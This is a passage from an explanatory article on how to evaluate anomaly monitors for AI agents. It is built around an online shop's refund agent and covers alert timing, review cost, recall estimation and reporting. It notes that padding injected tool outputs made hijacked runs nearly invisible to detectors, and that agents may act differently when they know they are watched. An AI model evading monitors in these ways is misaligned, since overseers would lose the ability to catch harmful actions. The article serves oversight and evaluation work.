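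A test also needs legitimate changes that look abnormal. If the shop raises its limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $100, a monitor trained on the old runs may flag every refund in between. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends using two to four weeks of data to establish normal behaviour, then updating that baseline weekly for an agent that is still changing and monthly or less often for a stable one. AWS warns that a baseline never updated after launch will eventually make every day look anomalous.

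But a baseline that keeps moving can also make a real fault look normal. If an agent's refunds grow by 2% a week, each week looks much like the last, yet after a year they have nearly tripled (1.02^52 = 2.8). The test should therefore include both a harmless update, labelled normal, and a gradual fault, labelled anomalous.

Resetting the threshold after an update isn't enough. Abbasi and colleagues reset it using 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain, aiming for the same number of alerts as before. The simple model that used tool names still flagged 22% to 31% of normal runs on average, and the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

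### Alerts that arrive in time

A monitor that can stop an agent should get credit only for alerts that come before irreversible harm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures alert timing on 9,429 runs of coding agents, generated from 127 patterns of real incidents. Its early intervention rate (EIR) is the share of detected runs in which the first alert comes at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. An alert before that step gets no credit, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

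One monitor with 847 written rules detected 86% of the harmful runs, but its EIR was 0.23, compared with 0.24 for alerts at random times. More than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still doing harmless work.

EIR leaves out the runs that a monitor misses. If one monitor detects 10 of 100 harmful runs, 9 of them early, its EIR is 0.90. A second monitor that detects 80 of the runs, 60 of them early, has a lower EIR of 0.75, although it gives operators a chance to intervene in far more runs. Felicia and colleagues suggest multiplying EIR by recall, which gives 0.09 for the first monitor and 0.60 for the second.

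The three-step window also doesn't suit every agent. If the shop's agent refunds the kettle without consent, the first harmful step is the payment itself, and an alert one step later is too late. The shop could instead measure:

share stopped = anomalous runs flagged before the irreversible action / all anomalous runs

Checking only proposed refund calls would be cheaper and would also help limit false alarms. A monitor that checks all five steps must keep its false-positive rate to about 0.09% per check to stay within 0.45% per run, if mistakes at different steps are independent. But an agent can also do irreversible harm in a message, for instance by giving one customer another's address, so the shop would have to check some messages too.

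An alert at the end of a failed coding run can still keep a bad patch out of the product, but it comes too late to save the agent's work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed coding runs and finds that the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. In four runs, the agent lost the task within its first five steps.

### Reviewers' capacity and the cost of each run

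Reviewing the sensitive monitor's 543 alerts at five minutes each would take about 45 hours, or about an hour for each of the 45 real anomalies. A fair comparison would give every monitor the same number of alerts, set by how many the reviewers can handle.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* includes such a comparison on τ² runs. When people could review 10% of runs, a trained classifier that uses the words of each run found 72% of the false successes, with a precision of 50%. The best LLM judge found 13% (interval 8% to 17%), which is hardly better than chance, since picking 10% of runs at random would find about 10% of the false successes. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. It also ran about 3,400 times faster than the judge.

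The total cost of monitoring N runs is roughly:

cost = N × c + A × r + M × h

Here c is the price of running the monitor on one run, A the number of alerts, r the cost of reviewing one, M the number of missed anomalies and h the average harm each does. Suppose a review costs $4 and the two monitors in the F1 example cost the same to run. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the sensitive monitor raises 498 more alerts than the cautious one and misses 20 fewer anomalies. It is the better choice only if a missed anomaly costs more than about $100:

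498 × $4 / 20 = $99.60

The cautious monitor would be cheaper for a wrong refund on a $48 kettle. For a leaked address, the shop might choose differently, though it would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm. Rare disasters are also easy to miss in an average, so the shop may want a separate, more sensitive monitor for the few actions that could cause one.

### Estimating what a monitor missed

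Reviewing alerts alone can't reveal a monitor's recall. To estimate it, reviewers also have to label a random sample of unflagged runs.

In the example, the sensitive monitor leaves 9,457 of the 10,000 runs unflagged. Suppose reviewers label a random 1,000 of these and find one anomaly. Each sampled run stands for 9.457 unflagged runs, so the estimates are:

missed anomalies = 1 × 9,457 / 1,000 = 9.5

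recall = 45 / (45 + 9.5) = 83%

The monitor really missed five anomalies, which gives a recall of 90%. There is a 57% chance that the sample contains none of them, in which case the estimate would be 100%. But finding none doesn't show that the monitor is perfect. If it had missed 26 anomalies, the sample would still contain none of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 1,000/9,457)^26 = 0.055

So recall could be as low as 45 / (45 + 26) = 63%. To show it was at least 80%, reviewers would need to check about 2,100 unflagged runs and find no anomalies, which would take 175 hours.

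Reviewers can save time by sampling more heavily where anomalies are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged runs scored just below the threshold, and reviewers label 500 of these and 500 of the other 8,457. If they find three anomalies in the first group and none in the second, they estimate six missed anomalies (3 × 1,000/500) and a recall of 88%. But the second group could still contain as many as 49 missed anomalies. If the monitor gives low scores to failures it doesn't recognize, most of the missed anomalies will be in that group.

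Planted faults can supplement this sample, but the evaluator should report recall on them separately.

### Controls and fair comparisons

Every evaluation should include a monitor that sees only the length of a run, and this monitor should be able to fit a nonlinear function of length. In CatchBench, the gain of 0.147 from dependency features vanished once the size model could be nonlinear. For localization, the equivalent control always names the same position. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the Traverse paper, uses natural failures whose first mistakes are spread out enough that no fixed position is a good guess.

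It also helps to change a feature that the detector may be relying on and measure recall again. In AgentDrift, hijacked runs tend to have short tool outputs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected tool output, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the simple model that used tool names and from 68% to zero for the sequence model. An attacker controls this text and could add the same padding, although they didn't test whether the longer attacks would still work on the agent.

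The results should give the average and spread over several seeds, say ten, or over repeated calls for an LLM judge. Ten seeds require ten times the training compute, but the results should still include them.

When two monitors read the same runs, the evaluator should compare them run by run. Suppose A catches 80 of 100 anomalies and B catches 74. Eight were caught only by A and two only by B. With b = 8, c = 2 and n = 100:

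standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 0.031

The 95% interval for A's lead of six percentage points then runs from about 0 to 12. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between −6 and 18. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the same customers or tasks appear many times, the evaluator should resample whole groups of runs, as Abbasi and colleagues did with 117 groups of AgentDojo tasks.

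### Sealed, refreshed, private and public data

An organizer can seal a test set, meaning keep its runs and labels secret, to stop developers from tuning their monitors to it and to keep it out of LLM judges' training data. Developers submit a monitor and get back a score. The organizer also has to limit how often each team can submit, because a team with unlimited attempts could still tune its monitor to the scores.

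Keeping the test set secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like the missing holidays in the taxi data. The organizer could publish a sample of similar runs from the start, then release the sealed set when a new one replaces it. New sets are easy to produce for benchmarks like MAADBench.

A company could apply the same arrangement to its production traces. Outside teams would send their monitors, and the company would run them on its own computers and release only summary scores. The runs would be realistic, and customers' data wouldn't leave the company. But outsiders would have to trust the company's labels, and a judge that uses another company's model couldn't be tested unless the traces were sent to that company. The results might also apply only to the agent that produced the traces.

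Public synthetic data have nearly the opposite strengths. Anyone can inspect them and repeat the test, which is how Abbasi and colleagues discovered that the text "2026" appears in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training runs but only 5% of its hijacked ones. Felicia and colleagues generate runs because real rogue behaviour is too rare for statistics and doesn't come with a matching normal run. They say they deliberately made their traces look cleaner and don't consider this a limitation, but it is one, because a monitor may find anomalies more easily in tidy traces than in messy ones.

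It works best to develop and debug monitors on public runs and use private runs for the final comparison. Agents may behave differently if their input reveals that they are being monitored, so runs from an announced test can differ from those in normal operation.

### A specification for one evaluation

Suppose the online shop's support agent handles 2,500 runs a week, and the shop wants to compare a set of rules, a trained sequence model and an LLM judge. Its reviewers can handle 90 alerts per 10,000 runs. At a prevalence of 0.5%, they could review every alert from a monitor with 90% recall and 50% precision.

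| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Anomaly | A refund that breaks the shop's policy or differs from what the customer agreed to, whatever the cause |
| Unit | One run |
| Timing | An alert counts only if it comes before the refund tool acts |
| What monitors may read | The policy and the trace up to the proposed refund |
| Training data | Weeks 1 to 6, with labels for 500 normal runs and 80 planted anomalies of four types |
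| Threshold | Set on weeks 7 and 8, without labels, to flag 0.9% of runs |
| Test data | All 10,000 runs from weeks 9 to 12, with a model update at the start of week 11 |
| Planted test | 200 anomalies of five types in a copy of the shop's system, and 200 clean runs of the same tasks |
| Review | Every flagged run, and 1,000 random runs that no monitor flagged |
| Controls | Run length alone, and a random choice of runs |
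| Decision | The monitor that stops the most bad refunds within its 90 alerts; if the paired interval includes zero, the cheapest |

The fifth type of planted anomaly appears only in the test, so it shows how well the trained model detects a type it wasn't trained on. The clean runs from the copied system show whether a monitor is only detecting that a run came from the copy. The rules have no adjustable threshold, so they may raise more or fewer than 90 alerts, and the shop should report how many they raise.

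The review would take about 150 hours if each monitor stayed within its limit: 42 for the training runs, 23 for the alerts and 83 for the unflagged runs. A second reviewer should check every run that the first calls anomalous and a sample of the others.

Reviewers check every alert, so the shop knows how many bad refunds each monitor caught and can compare the three monitors without knowing what they all missed. It needs the 1,000 unflagged runs only to estimate recall. If a monitor raises 45 false alarms, the shop will know that the monitor's false-positive rate is between about 0.3% and 0.6%.

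Small differences between the monitors will remain uncertain. With about 50 natural anomalies, a lead of 12 percentage points could have an interval from 0 to 24. The shop could wait for more data or rely partly on the planted anomalies. It should also report weeks 9 and 10 separately from weeks 11 and 12, so that the average doesn't hide a failure after the model update.

### What to report

*Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026), an IETF draft, is a useful comparison from computer networking. It covers rule-based, statistical and machine-learning methods. The draft is an individual submission still in progress, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

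Anjum wants every evaluation to report the F1 of a detector that flags everything. At prevalence p, that is:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that flags every case gets an F1 of 0.57 when 40% of cases are anomalous and about 0.10 when 5% are. In Anjum's study, three of eight detectors had an F1 of 0.582, the same score that flagging every case would give. Their ROC-AUC was between 0.17 and 0.22. The best detector's F1 fell from 0.906 to 0.670 when Anjum recalculated it for a prevalence of 5%. The same detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.960 on his data but 0.33 to 0.52 on another team's.

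The draft's August version, *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection* (2026), lists what a report must contain. The table compares it with a minimum list for agent monitors:

| Minimum for an agent monitor | In the August draft's required list? |
|---|---|
| Definition of an anomaly, unit and prevalence | Mostly: the test set and its prevalence |
| What the monitor may read and which labels it trains on | Only whether labelled anomalies helped to set the threshold |
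| Dates, agent version, backbone and method of splitting | Only the exact version of the dataset |
| Recall for each type of anomaly, with natural and planted ones separate | Only overall recall |
| False-positive rate and number of normal runs | No |
| Precision at several stated prevalences | Precision on the test set, and the F1 for flagging everything |
| Share of anomalies stopped before harm | No, though the draft elsewhere recommends reporting delays |
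| Number of unflagged runs that people checked | No |
| Cost per run and hours of review | No |
| Results for run length or position alone | No |
| Spread over seeds and paired intervals | Spread over repetitions, but no paired intervals |

Some of the gaps reflect the different subject, since a network has no backbone model to name. For unflagged cases, Anjum instead wants operators to test detectors on past data with known faults, because operators rarely learn about the faults a detector missed. He adds that an alert is in practice a miss if it arrives after a user has reported the problem. The September version also forbids point adjustment.

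A more serious disagreement is over Anjum's recommendation to use ROC-AUC as the main measure for deciding whether to accept a detector. Monitor B has a ROC-AUC of 0.90, so it could pass such a test even though about 40 of every 41 alerts would be false at a prevalence of 0.5%. Anjum also recommends reporting PR-AUC, but Monitor B's would be 0.77 on a test set where 40% of runs were anomalous and only 0.025 at a prevalence of 0.5%.
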